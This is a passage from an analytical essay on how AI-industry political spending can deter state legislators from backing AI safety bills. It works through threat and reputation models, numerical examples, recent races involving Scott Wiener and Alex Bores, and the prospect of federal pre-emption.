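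A group can also threaten many legislators with the same reserve. The sugar industry's 17 committees had $800,000 left over. If they could threaten each of the 435 winners of House races with all of it, the threats would total $348 million. Contribution limits greatly reduce this total. Only 11 of the committees held at least $10,000, the most each could give one candidate, so together they could threaten each winner with $110,000. Those threats would still total $48 million, about 40 times what the committees gave in House races. Independent expenditures have no limit, so a super PAC can threaten every legislator with its whole reserve.

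Chamon and Kaplan tested the theory on US House elections from 1984 to 1990. The theory implies that a group with a narrow interest should almost never give to both candidates in a race, since the gifts would cancel each other out. Even in the closest races, only 7.4% of these groups' money went to such offsetting gifts, while standard models predict that nearly all of it would. The theory also implies that these groups should give mainly to candidates who are sure to win. Candidates with more than 60% of the vote received about $182,000 from them on average, compared with $133,000 for candidates in closer races.

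Meta's support for safe Texas incumbents fits this pattern, but a company that only wanted access would also support them. The theory is also hard to test using spending totals, because a group may spend very little either because it frightens every legislator or because it frightens none. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document, and their model covers neither primaries nor competition between interest groups.

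A threat also has to be believable, and punishing a legislator after the vote costs a company money without changing the result. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) shows why a group might punish anyway. In the model, a group approaches a series of officials, each of whom has seen how it treated the earlier ones. Some groups always punish a refusal. Others would rather save the money, but punish early refusals so that later officials will think they always do.

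The example has ten officials. An official loses 3 units by agreeing and 1.3 units if punished, and the group loses 1 unit each time it punishes someone. The group would certainly punish a refusal by any of the first six, so it needs to pay each of them only 1.7 units instead of 3. It has no reputational reason to punish the last official, because there are no others left to deter. In a legislature, a larger majority gives a company more people to deter, and so a stronger reason to attack the first backer.

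### When numbers dilute a threat

Suppose a bill has 59 backers, as SB 53 had in the Assembly, and needs 41 votes. A company defeats one backer and has enough money to campaign against five more. The other 58 expect it to choose those five at random from the legislators who still support the bill. Each campaign raises its target's chance of losing by 40 percentage points.

| Backers who hold firm | Chance of an attack on each | Added risk of losing the seat |
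|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 40 points |
| 10 | 50% | 20 points |
| 20 | 25% | 10 points |
| 40 | 12.5% | 5 points |
| 58 | 8.6% | 3.4 points |
| 67 | 7.5% | just under 3 points |

Suppose also that 18 of the 58 will abandon the bill if the added risk is more than 3 points, while the other 40 will accept up to 5 points. The 18 drop their support, leaving 40 votes, and the bill fails if the new member also opposes it. The company has changed 19 votes by winning one race. At $12.5 million per seat changed, winning all 19 races would have cost $237.5 million.

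If the bill had started with 68 backers, the remaining 67 would each face slightly less than 3 points of added risk, and none would give up. Extra backers can therefore protect one another from a threat as well as from an attack. This works when the company can afford only a few campaigns and each backer expects most of the others to keep supporting the bill. If only ten are likely to keep supporting it, each of them faces 20 points of added risk and has a good reason to give up too.

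A company can overcome this protection by announcing whom it will attack first. The first backer on its list then faces a certain attack and gives in, which puts the next one in the same position. If everyone believes the list, money for a single campaign could break up the whole majority. Police can use the same method. The policy scholar Mark Kleiman argued that when they can't punish every offence, they should warn potential offenders and then punish a few severely, as *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* explains. The best response is to protect whoever is at the top of the list, so a union or party that can pay for one strong defence may save many votes.

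The risks that legislators would accept in this example are invented, and real legislators differ widely. Six Texas representatives changed their votes on vouchers after Abbott's campaign, while 21 Indiana senators ignored Trump's threat. A failed attack can also reassure the people it was meant to frighten. *Quid pro quo in independent campaign support by special interest groups?*, by Balles, Matter and Stutzer, offers broader evidence from more than 1,100 bills in the US House between 2005 and 2018. It found that independent spending was associated with how members voted, even after controlling for their usual voting and their districts' preferences, and found little sign that local news coverage weakened the link. This doesn't show that the money changed the votes, because groups may spend on members who were already moving towards them.

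Leading the Future could make a threat of this kind. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, 2026 and reported $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an Intercept analysis. The $34 million would pay for six $5 million campaigns. But the network may simply have been cautious. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that AI committees had held back because they realised how unpopular the technology had become.

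### Sponsors who run for higher office

Extra votes protect legislators only while they stay in the legislature. When Alex Bores ran for Congress, the other 118 Assembly members who had voted for the RAISE Act could not share the attacks with him. Legislators who write prominent bills are often ambitious, so a company can wait until they run for another office. It will usually have to pay more than it would in a legislative primary, and the attack won't change any votes in the state legislature. The attack is mainly useful as a warning to others who might sponsor such bills.

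Wiener, by contrast, won his race for Congress in November, taking the San Francisco seat of the retiring Nancy Pelosi, a former House speaker. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that he defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. The Phoenix Project, which opposed Wiener, reports in *The Astroturf Network’s Choice* that his campaign had raised $5.7 million, more than twice as much as Chan's.

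AI money also helped Wiener. Public First Action, part of the network that supports stronger safeguards, put another $3 million behind him, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). That was more than half of what his own campaign had raised. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI safety bill could see Bores as a warning or Wiener as encouragement. Neither case shows how sponsoring a bill affects a career, because both men ran in unusual races and had strengths and weaknesses unrelated to AI.

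Wiener's victory also takes him out of the state Senate, so someone else will have to carry California's next AI safety bill, just as if he had been voted out.

### Rival money and public opinion

Donors who support regulation can weaken a threat by promising to defend the legislators it targets. In the example with 58 remaining backers, suppose legislators expect a pro-regulation group to answer every attack, so that an attack raises the chance of losing by only 10 points. The added risk for each backer falls from 3.4 points to 0.9, and the 18 who would have abandoned the bill keep supporting it. The group has to spend money only if the company attacks. But a little-known committee chair may find it harder to get help than Wiener and Bores, who were well known to national donors.

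The public's view of technology companies also gives legislators some protection. An attack can produce a backlash if voters find out who is paying for it. The Phoenix Project cites a University of Southern California poll in which only 6% of the state's voters had a "very favorable" opinion of its major technology companies. A quarter had a "very unfavorable" one, and half supported a moratorium on data centres. These answers aren't about safety rules, though, and most voters will never learn how their legislator voted on an AI bill. Committees can also avoid the subject by advertising about crime or taxes.

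### Letting others pay

When several companies would benefit from defeating a bill, each may hope that the others will pay. Suppose ten companies would each gain $20 million if a bill failed, and a campaign certain to block it would cost $50 million. Together they would gain $200 million, but none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would prefer to contribute nothing while the other nine paid.

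*Inside the West Wing* (2022) describes this problem, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965, as a standard explanation for low political spending. In the paper's own model, the explanation is instead that the government chooses how many interest groups to make deals with. *Interest Groups Money Doesn't Elect Most Politicians* reports that only 5% of American publicly traded firms contribute to campaigns.

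AI companies may find it easier to share the cost because so few donors are involved. A single $25 million gift to Leading the Future would pay for five $5 million campaigns. But relying on a few donors is risky, as Greg Brockman's refusal to give again showed. Companies are also especially tempted to let others pay to build a reputation for punishing legislators, since every company that dislikes regulation benefits from that reputation even if it didn't pay.

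Extra backers for a bill make it harder for the companies to coordinate their attacks. One firm might pay for a single campaign, but attacking 19 seats would need many firms to agree on the targets and on who pays for each.

### Going through Congress

The industry can also press Congress to pass a law that overrides state AI rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. The state rules would then lose their force however many state legislators had supported them. A single federal law could displace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the industry's committees want a national rulebook of this kind.

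Supporters of federal pre-emption have so far found it difficult to block state AI regulation through Congress. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Ordinary bills usually need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a pre-emption bill would probably need votes from both parties.

Companies gain less from attacking state legislators if Congress might pre-empt state laws. If a company thinks Congress has an even chance of overriding state laws soon, blocking a $200 million state bill is worth about $100 million to it. At $12.5 million per seat changed, the break-even number of backers in the California Assembly is then 49 instead of 57. If the industry gave up on getting Congress to override state laws, blocking a state bill would be worth more again, and companies would have more reason to spend money on state legislators.
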